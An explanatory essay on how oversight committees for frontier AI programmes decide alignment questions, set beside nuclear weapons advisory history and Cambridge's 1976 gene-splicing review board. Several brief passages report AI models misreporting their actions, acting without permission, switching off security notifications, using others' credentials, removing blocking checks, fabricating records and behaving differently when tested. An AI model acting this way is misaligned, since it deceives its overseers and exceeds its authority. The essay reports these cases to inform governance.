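# Oversight committees for frontier AI programmes: legitimacy, accountability and alignment decisions

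## What an oversight committee decides, and how to judge one

An oversight committee is a small body with formal power to advise on, delay, stop or direct a frontier AI programme, which is an organised effort by a company or one or more states to build the most capable AI systems. Some are part of a company's board of directors, others are outside trusts or panels of senior staff, and some are only proposals for governments. In each case a few people can, at least on paper, change what happens to a technology that affects many others.

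Much of their work is ordinary risk management, such as checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but alignment decisions are harder. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. In an alignment decision, the choice to train, use or release a model depends on how far people can trust its alignment. OpenAI made one in September 2026, when it dropped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the two reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The tests could show that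 the model had got worse, but someone still had to decide how large a decline should stop a release.

### Four powers

Committees differ most in their powers, and it helps to distinguish four: advising, delaying or vetoing, appointing and dismissing, and directing.

An advisory committee gives an opinion, and someone else decides. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, lets the company's leadership reject that advice. Advisers whom management ignores can still go public or resign. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recounts that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the company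 that makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A committee can carry out a threat of mass resignation only once, because the resignations effectively end it, as they did at Axon.

A committee with the power to delay or veto can stop something that the company wants to do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, can hold back a release. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority threshold can bias a board towards inaction, and if the board's only power is a veto, inaction means that the release goes ahead. If every release needs the committee's approval, inaction blocks the release instead.

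The power to appoint and dismiss applies to people rather than models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that chooses company directors. This power can change a company substantially over a few years, but by itself it gives a committee no say over a release planned for next week.

The last power is the power to direct, which means giving positive orders, such as to train a particular model or devote a set share of computing power to safety work. A company's full board has this power in principle, and so would a committee at the head of a national programme. Unlike a veto, it can make people do safety research they would rather skip. But a committee that uses it is running what it was set up to check, and has its own past choices to defend.

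How firmly a committee's decisions bind a company depends partly on the law. According to Schuett and colleagues, an ethics board inside a company can hardly ever make legally binding decisions. An external board can if a contract gives it that power, but a company that ignores the board faces at most liability for breach of contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board, for example with a majority as large as the board's own. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

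### Where a programme needs a decision

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them, so neither is guaranteed to see every case. Splitting internal deployment in two is useful because letting a model answer staff questions and letting it do AI research carry different risks. That makes four decisions, and the evidence differs a lot between them.

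Before a training run starts there is no model to test, so a committee can look at how the previous model behaved, the plan for the run and the strength of the sandbox (the sealed computing environment that holds the model). The previous model's behaviour is an unreliable guide, because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says, evidence good enough for one generation may not be good enough for the next. During the run, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause.

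In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star", so a committee that had to approve a run that autumn would have had something less than a safety case to review. Two months later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for the industry. A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve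 human control* (2026) that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

Internal use provides the first evidence of how a model behaves in real work. OpenAI describes an agent, a model that acts through software tools, whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. A test designer would probably not have thought of that case. But monitors miss things, and the way a few thousand researchers use a model may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Formal policy has also covered this stage less fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but internal ones only in some cases.

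A model that does AI research has substantial access to tools, computing power and the company's own systems. Its mistakes can end up in its successors and in the evidence a committee uses. OpenAI, for example, uses AI auditors to search for misbehaviour in other models. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A committee that relies on such findings is therefore also trusting the auditor models.

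The most evidence about a model is available at release, including fixed tests, records of internal use, adversarial audits and replays of real conversations. But by then the company has also spent the most and stands to lose the most by waiting. Company safety policies typically call for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A committee whose power begins at release knows more than it would have earlier, but the company has already taken the risks of training and internal use.

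### Fact and value in one vote

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if the model is aligned and a loss L if it is not, and that holding it back brings neither. Call the probability of misalignment p. The expected value of release is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

and this is above zero only when p is below B / (B + L).

Suppose B is 1, and two committee members who have read the same test results agree that p is 5%. One expects a misaligned model to do damage that the company could repair, and puts L at 9. Her limit is therefore 1/10, or 10%. Release is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.50 for her, so she votes for it. The other is thinking of irreversible harm and puts L at 99, so his limit is 1/100, or 1%. Release is worth 0.95 − 4.95 = −4.00 for him, so he votes against it.

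Neither of them has misread the evidence. Better tests would make them agree only by moving p a long way, to below 1%, where both would vote to release, or above 10%, where both would vote to wait. If p is anywhere in between, they disagree, however good the tests are. L depends partly on values and partly on a forecast of what a misaligned model would do. But an evaluation cannot determine how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a medical treatment that arrives a year sooner.

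Two members who both put L at 9 would also disagree if one thought p was 5% and the other 15%. Outsiders could not tell this disagreement from one over L, which is a reason for a committee to publish its estimate of the risk separately from the level of risk it was willing to accept. Schuett and colleagues list setting that acceptable level among the reasons risk assessment is so difficult, and people also disagree about whether experts or elected representatives should set it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders say that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, but their text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

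The formula is crude. It treats release as all or nothing, when a company can release in stages, and it assumes that waiting does no harm. More seriously, it treats p as known. AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and might be expected to behave better then, but OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Test-based estimates of p can therefore be too high or too low, so a committee cannot just add a safety margin on one side. Some serious failures may also be too rare to appear in any test or in routine use. Members can therefore honestly disagree about p by a factor of ten, and the formula does not help them resolve that disagreement.

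The other serious problem is whose losses the committee counts in L. Schuett and colleagues note that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most. Suppose the true loss is 99, but nine-tenths of it falls on people whom nobody on the committee speaks for or thinks about. Even well-meaning members would then count a loss of 9.9, set a limit of about 9%, and approve a 5% risk that they would have rejected if they had counted the full loss.

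### Legitimacy, accountability and two ways to fail

If every alignment decision contains a value judgement, technical skill alone cannot make a committee legitimate. A committee is legitimate when the people affected by its decisions have reason to accept them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf treats legitimacy as a relation between a body and those it governs. On this view, the same committee might be legitimate to a company's shareholders but not to the public.

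Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part, from output legitimacy, which comes from how good the results are. A committee has some input legitimacy if an elected parliament chose its members, and some output legitimacy if its past refusals turned out to have prevented accidents. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the process in between. Her criteria for it include transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation, so a committee that hears objections before it votes and publishes its reasons afterwards does well on process.

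Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that input and output legitimacy can partly compensate for each other, but that good process cannot make up for a lack of either, and bad process damages both. Both scholars had the European Union in mind, which has voters and treaties. A company committee has neither, so its input legitimacy starts low. Output legitimacy is also hard to earn, because nobody sees the accidents the committee prevents when it rightly says no.

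Accountability is narrower. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A committee chair who must defend an approval before a parliamentary inquiry, and who can lose her seat over it, is accountable in this sense. Publishing an annual report is not enough, because it explains her conduct without exposing her to questions, judgement or consequences.

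An oversight committee is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees, or one faction, instead of those it was set up to serve. This can happen without a bribe. For example, a company might pay its committee members on one-year contracts and decline to renew a member who has voted no twice. The others would notice, and might become less willing to vote no themselves. Schuett and colleagues see the same danger in direct funding, which a company can use as leverage. They prefer arrangements like Meta's, in which the company pays several years' funding into a trust in advance.

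Even an independent-minded committee can go wrong through information dependence, which means relying on the organisation it oversees, or on that organisation's AI systems, for the evidence it judges by. For example, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, in setting capability thresholds. According to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

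Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company with access to its models, data and staff, reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI signed agreements with four such groups in November 2026. Under the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, the assessors may publish what they learn from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused an attestation, so readers can at least learn that something is missing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

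### Five questions for any committee

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. They wrote for companies that are setting up a board. An outsider can largely judge a board by asking five questions.

- Who appoints the members? If the company fills each vacancy, it can change the committee's direction over time. A committee that picks its own successors is more independent of the company, though also further from everyone else.
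- Who can remove the members or override the decision? Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never for the substance of a decision. With a purely internal panel the question is almost moot, since senior management can disband it.
- What does the committee see? Insiders get information more easily, while an external body depends on public sources and on what the company decides to share. A company can also bury the important page in a long document. Time counts too: Axon's board had two official meetings a year.
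- What can it order, and can it act without an invitation? A committee that meets only when the company calls it cannot respond to an emergency, whatever its charter allows.
- To whom does it answer? Schuett and colleagues leave this largely open. They suggest that a central body, a "meta oversight board", could oversee the boards of several companies, and someone would then have to appoint that one.

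## Nuclear weapons in the United States: scientific advisers and elected leaders

The United States faced an early version of these problems in the 1940s, when its government held a monopoly on nuclear technology at home. A few scientists understood the weapons, a few officials had the power to make decisions about them, and almost nobody else knew enough to question either group. Most of the documents are now public, so historians can compare what the advisers said with what happened next.

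### The Interim Committee of 1945

In early May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up and chaired an Interim Committee to advise him on the atomic bomb, which the army's Manhattan Project was building in secret. According to the Nuclear Museum, the other members were his assistant George Harrison, two senior officials from the navy and the State Department, the science administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, and James Byrnes, who represented President Truman. Four physicists from the project formed a Scientific Panel to advise the committee. On 1 June the committee also met executives from DuPont, Westinghouse and two other companies, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Several members were helping to run the programme they were advising on, and none came from outside the war effort.

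Accounts differ on whether the committee was supposed to discuss using the bomb at all. OSTI's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, a US Department of Energy history, lists the bomb's proper use in wartime among the committee's tasks. But Gordon Arneson, the committee's recording secretary, recalled in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Arneson and Johnson, 1990) that Stimson reserved that question for himself and General George Marshall. Arneson said in another interview, in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, that scientists raised the question anyway and that the committee reached the same conclusion as Stimson. If he was right, the committee was hardly a check on the decision, since Stimson, its chairman, had already made up his mind and had not asked for its view.

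Some of the pressure came from seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the basic science secret for more than a few years, and that an arms race would start the morning after it revealed the bomb. An international agreement could prevent the race, but a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb against it with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. They added that even someone who expected no agreement had a reason to wait, because the American lead would grow until the race began.

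James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. He had to leave it with an assistant. A military censor later inked out one sentence and softened another, which had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone".

The Scientific Panel answered on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It reported that fellow scientists disagreed, but said it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems. But whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was a political question, and the panel's answer helped settle the matter. *The Manhattan Project* recounts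 that the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June and recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The panel had also wanted to inform Russia, France and China beforehand and ask for their suggestions on cooperation. The committee recommended only that Truman tell the Allied leaders, at their meeting in July, that the United States had a new kind of weapon.

Congress had almost no part in this. Stimson briefed three or four of its leaders, who promised complete secrecy, and otherwise asked for money without saying what it was for. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain a formal veto over American use of the bomb against other countries. Congress had no such power and did not know about the agreement. When its atomic energy committee heard the terms in May 1947, several members walked out in anger, according to Arneson and Johnson.

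The Chicago group had estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Truman announced a Soviet atomic explosion in September 1949, just over four years later.

### The hydrogen bomb report of 1949

By then the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had moved the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with five commissioners. A General Advisory Committee of scientists, appointed by the president and chaired by Oppenheimer, advised them. After the Soviet test the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would use an ordinary atomic bomb to start a much larger fusion reaction.

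Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none of them would endorse the idea. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more work on battlefield weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material. They explained that theory alone could not show whether a design for the Super would work, so it would have to be built and tested. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. If it succeeded, there would be no limit to the size of the explosion, because the fuel was cheap and the designers could always add more.

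The advisers all agreed that an all-out effort to build the super bomb would be wrong at that moment, but they disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote in a majority annex that the bomb "should never be produced" and might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language in a minority annex, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they attached a condition. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build such weapons, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

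The committee's case mixed several kinds of claim, and they fared differently.

| Claim in October 1949 | Kind of claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A determined effort would probably produce a weapon within five years | Technical forecast | The United States tested a device in three |
| Smaller super bombs could not compete economically with atomic bombs | Technical forecast | Later designs made them practical |
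| It was "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade | Forecast about a rival | It tested one in 1955 |
| Atomic bombs were sufficient for retaliation | Strategic judgement | No war put it to the test |
| The weapon should never exist | Moral judgement | No event could prove it right or wrong |

The members had expertise in only some of the issues they addressed. Hewlett and Duncan note in *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, that the physical sciences dominated the committee so heavily that the commission saw a need for a separate advisory body on the life sciences. Yet the majority cited the global effects of radioactivity as one reason for their alarm.

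### Five commissioners and a president

The commissioners could normally decide on new types of weapon themselves after consulting the Defense Department, but they thought this choice was too important and took it to the president. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum to Truman, set out eleven technical premises that all five commissioners accepted, including that development would probably take at least three years and that the Soviet Union could probably manage it in a similar time. The commissioners also agreed on a list of broader considerations, but split three to two on what to recommend.

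David Lilienthal, the chairman, thought the bomb would add nothing to American strength and would undermine the country's efforts for peace. Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth also voted against it. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control, then develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean worried that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. All five had accepted the same technical premises, so it is not obvious that better data on those points would have changed any votes.

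Smyth argued that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a full-speed programme. That is a good reason to wait when delay does little harm, but the commissioners had also agreed that matching a serious Soviet effort "would require vigorous action now". Even if a refusal were later reversed, the country could have lost years that it could not get back.

Truman asked three men to advise him: Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who wanted it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who was undecided. According to Oxford University Press, Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' recommendation straight to Truman, bypassing the other two. When the three met Truman on 31 January 1950, he had already decided to go ahead, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. Arneson, by then on the State Department's staff, remembered that Acheson had also talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer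 and Lilienthal, but they did not persuade him. Acheson's staff thought that other countries would build the bomb whatever the United States did.

Truman was entitled to overrule his advisers because he had won the 1948 election, they were unelected, and much of their advice was on matters where physicists had no special authority. His decision was an ordinary use of democratic control and, in Schmidt's terms, had input legitimacy. If six scientists could have blocked him on moral grounds, voters would have had no way to remove them.

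The process was much weaker. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), which is a few sentences long, Truman told the public that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, reproduced in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he restricted any further official information. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. The public did know there was a choice to make. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* mentions a long *New York Times* article on 18 January and public comments by two senators just before the announcement. But people could not read the arguments on either side or learn how large the programme had become.

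The unelected advisers had asked for more openness. The General Advisory Committee wanted the government to declassify enough information to explain the weapon's likely effects in a public statement, and the commissioners all thought public discussion was necessary.

Truman's advisers had also asked whether a programme to establish the bomb's feasibility would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" that came later. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper that Truman commissioned on the same day, quotes their question. The General Advisory Committee had already explained why such a programme might do so. If only a test could show that the bomb worked, establishing its feasibility would require building one.

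### A new design

Truman had no better forecast than the scientists he overruled. Seven months after his announcement, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense. The design that the committee had considered used heat from an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion fuel. Nobody could show that the reaction would then spread through the rest of the fuel, and starting it might take large amounts of tritium, which was scarce.

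In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found another approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate stage of fusion fuel before it ignites. Compressed fuel burns far more readily. The United States tested Mike, a device based on this design, on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, according to *This Day In History*.

The committee therefore estimated the odds well but was wrong about what the weapon would be like. Oppenheimer changed his mind once the new design appeared, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build a bomb, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. His reversal is hard to reconcile with the majority annex, which objected that the weapon might become an instrument of genocide, because a more practical design does not answer that objection.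 It suggests that doubts about feasibility had carried more weight in 1949 than the annex made clear. A president reading the annex could not have told which of its objections would still stand after a technical breakthrough.

The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the committee's advice was basically correct. He wrote *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* after the government had declassified most of the committee's report. In it, he imagined two histories in which Truman had refused to pursue the hydrogen bomb, one likely and one as bad as he found plausible, and concluded that large atomic bombs would have kept the country safe even in the second. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on how Stalin would have behaved, which historians cannot settle from archives.

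### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but kept his security clearance as a consultant. In November 1953 William Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Borden had until recently been executive director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, which had pressed for the hydrogen bomb. The government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and a three-man board held a closed hearing in the spring of 1954.

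Much of the hearing concerned Oppenheimer's old contacts with communists and lies he had told security officers, but it also covered the advice he had given in 1949. The transcript extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* show the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, pressing him on the statement that a super bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer conceded that the annex had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Robb had a point, because the absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back, and an adviser who reports a committee's view should also report such doubts.

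The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one. Strauss, who had favoured the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now their chairman, and Smyth, who had opposed it, cast the only vote for Oppenheimer. The commissioners in the majority based their decision on his character and associations, and denied relying on his views about the bomb. The board's majority, however, had called his conduct over the bomb disturbing.

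Bush told the board that no one should lose the chance to serve the country for expressing strong opinions. Schuett and colleagues' rule that a company should never remove board members for the substance of a decision guards against the same danger. Revoking an adviser's clearance can get round such a rule, because an adviser who cannot read the documents is of little use even if nobody formally dismisses him. The hearing showed advisers that an unwelcome opinion could become evidence against them years later. Many scientists were angry and some became more cautious, but it is harder to establish how far the hearing silenced them. President Eisenhower created a new science advisory committee in 1957, with Rabi among its members, and it gave the president independent advice on a nuclear test ban.

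### The committee that wanted more

Congress had created its own overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in 1946. The committee had members from both houses and could send bills to either, and the law required the AEC to keep it fully informed. In 1950 it had eighteen members and a small staff under Borden. After Congress's ignorance during the war, this was a large gain in democratic control.

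The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy soon became an advocate for the programme. In 1949 Lilienthal and the other AEC commissioners told Truman that a subcommittee had visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned enthusiastic about an immediate, top-priority effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The members had learned about the bomb partly from scientists who wanted to build it. They had adopted the aims of one faction within the programme, which is a form of capture even though three of the AEC's five commissioners opposed the project.

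Civilian nuclear power made the problem worse. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and required the AEC both to promote and to license the new industry. In 1956 the agency's own safety advisers warned that they did not have enough evidence to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC approved construction anyway and kept the warning from the public. Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, protested, and in 1957 Congress required the safety advisers to publish their reports on individual reactors. The Joint Committee could therefore still act as a check, but in the same year it promoted the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident.

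The AEC's two duties continued to conflict. In the mid-1960s its researchers found that a severe accident could be worse than an earlier study had suggested, but the agency did not release their work until 1973. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's rules for reactors made a mockery of the new environmental law. Congress abolished the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development. The Joint Committee ended in 1977.

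By splitting the agency, Congress removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the new regulator kept many of the old agency's staff and habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Truman could start or stop the hydrogen bomb programme by letter. The contractors who built the plants did not own the bombs or compete to sell them. By contrast, private companies develop the leading AI models, and a committee inside one company has no power over its competitors. A government that wanted to stop a training run would first need legal authority over the company, and probably the company's help to understand its work.

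Bombs also need special materials and large plants, and in 1949 the commissioners believed they could detect a first Soviet hydrogen bomb test from a distance. AI training needs large facilities too, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy, and a dangerous result in testing leaves no fallout for another country to measure. Unlike bombs, some AI models can recognise that they are being tested.

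The hydrogen bomb and AI also differ in their benefits. The commissioners could see no peaceful use for the bomb, so refusing to develop it would deprive the public of nothing except, perhaps, military security. Holding back an AI model can delay useful medicine or software as well as profits. Civilian nuclear power is a closer match because it too had private owners and customers who wanted the product. But a power company needed a federal licence to build a reactor, so the regulator could demand evidence before construction began.

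## Lay citizens as judges of technical risk: gene splicing in Cambridge and public input to AI

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked nine residents, none of them a research scientist, whether genetic engineering in the city's laboratories would endanger people living nearby. Scientists and officials had argued over the hydrogen bomb mostly among themselves. AI companies have also consulted the public since 2023, but they have asked how a model should behave and kept the decisions for themselves.

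### The dispute at Harvard

Recombinant DNA work, or gene splicing, joins DNA from different organisms, and researchers usually grow the result in bacteria. Some biologists worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 leading researchers agreed to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California discussed how the work could continue safely. Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that nobody suggested a role for the towns around the laboratories.

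In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, issued guidelines that ranked physical containment from P1, the least restrictive kind of laboratory, to P4, the most restrictive. The guidelines also set levels of biological containment, which meant using microbes unlikely to spread to humans. EK2, for example, was a standard for weakened bacteria.

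In February 1976 Harvard, which wanted a P3 laboratory, placed a short notice in a local newspaper's classified advertisements for a public meeting about plans to "renovate" some biology space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. A committee of Harvard scientists found the plans safe, and a second committee approved the experiments on 4 June. The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab* quotes the second committee's chairman, Francis Pipkin, as saying "There is no evidence from which to decide." He added that there was no reason to think the work "ultra-dangerous". Without evidence, the committee could just as reasonably have decided to wait.

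Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe the university's review. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then learned of the plan from a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* and called a public hearing for 23 June. In the recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning acronyms, because most people in the room were laypeople.

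Vellucci asked whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. He was treating gene splicing as a local health hazard, over which Massachusetts cities had broad legal powers. After a second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, later extended by three more. Accounts differ on how much work the moratorium stopped. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published at the time by a left-wing scientists' group active in the dispute, says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments, while Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work.

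### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two common designs. With a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would have fought over the neutral members. A panel of scientists would have been no better, because scientists had started the dispute and most people who understood the subject had a view on it.

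So Sullivan approached nine residents himself. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, whose other members included an infectious-disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. None of them did genetic research, though several worked in health. According to Scheffler, one member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was close to Science for the People, so the board was not entirely free of prior views either. Harvard and MIT had no say in the appointments, but one city official made them all.

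The board could request plans and reports from the universities and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants, but it could not issue orders. It would then advise the health commissioner on a single question, whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. The council kept the power to turn that advice into law.

The board members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the wider debate, describes them cross-examining experts from both sides over five months. They met as a kind of citizens' court, and Scheffler says they required proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". No new technology could meet that standard if it were taken literally. *One city’s concern*, a 1977 press report, said the board found that neither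 the risks nor the advantages were properly known.

The board unanimously let the research go ahead under conditions that limited the damage an accident could do. In its report, it set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its remit. It also said its members had never been swayed by the "empathy factor", its term for concern that the universities might lose grants or staff if the city banned the work. A panel of biologists would have found that concern much harder to ignore.

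On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to put almost all of the board's recommendations into law. Vellucci had first proposed a complete ban and lost. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that he then voted for the rules but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal guidelines binding on everyone in the city and went further in several ways:

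- It banned any experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 and EK2 containment.
- It required at least EK2 containment for every P3 experiment.
- It told each institution to put technicians' representatives on its own safety committee, along with someone from the community who had no ties to the institution.
- It required laboratories to train their staff, test organisms for antibiotic resistance, check whether bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines and report unusual illnesses.
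- It created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

These rules made research harder. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden work that was "legal by NIH" standards. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until theirs was ready. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, defended the rules, saying they gave scientists a reason to create suitably safe organisms if none existed. Ackermann, who steered the ordinance through the council, had argued against a ban, saying scientists would only move their work to "basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

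The board spent a hundred hours in meetings to arrive at rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The best argument that this was worthwhile is that the process won support from people who had disagreed with each other. The Harvard Crimson reported that the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides, both admired the board's work. The council had split 5–4 over the moratorium but passed the ordinance unanimously, though Vellucci voted for it reluctantly.

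### What happened to the rules

The permanent committee soon declined. Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that in December 1977 it was still taking advice from former review board members on how to monitor research. By the spring of 1979 it had lost so many members that its chair said there would soon be no properly constituted committee. Worse, the city had accidentally repealed the whole ordinance in 1978. According to Scheffler, this came to light only in 1980, in a letter from Biogen, a biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge.

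Sullivan revived the committee and told it its job was "not to obstruct such activity". Biogen worked with the city on new rules. It accepted inspections and fees but did not want to reapply for its permit every year, so the city settled for an annual inspection. The council passed the new version 8–1 in 1981, with Vellucci against. According to the chief executive of another company, the Genetics Institute, Vellucci privately told him a year later to expect harsh criticism in public, "but don't worry I want you here".

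By then Cambridge badly wanted jobs and tax revenue. The 1976 board had kept the universities' money out of its deliberations, but its successor worked for a city that had a financial stake in the outcome. That looks like the beginning of regulatory capture, though companies still had to pay for safety measures and get separate approval for large-scale work.

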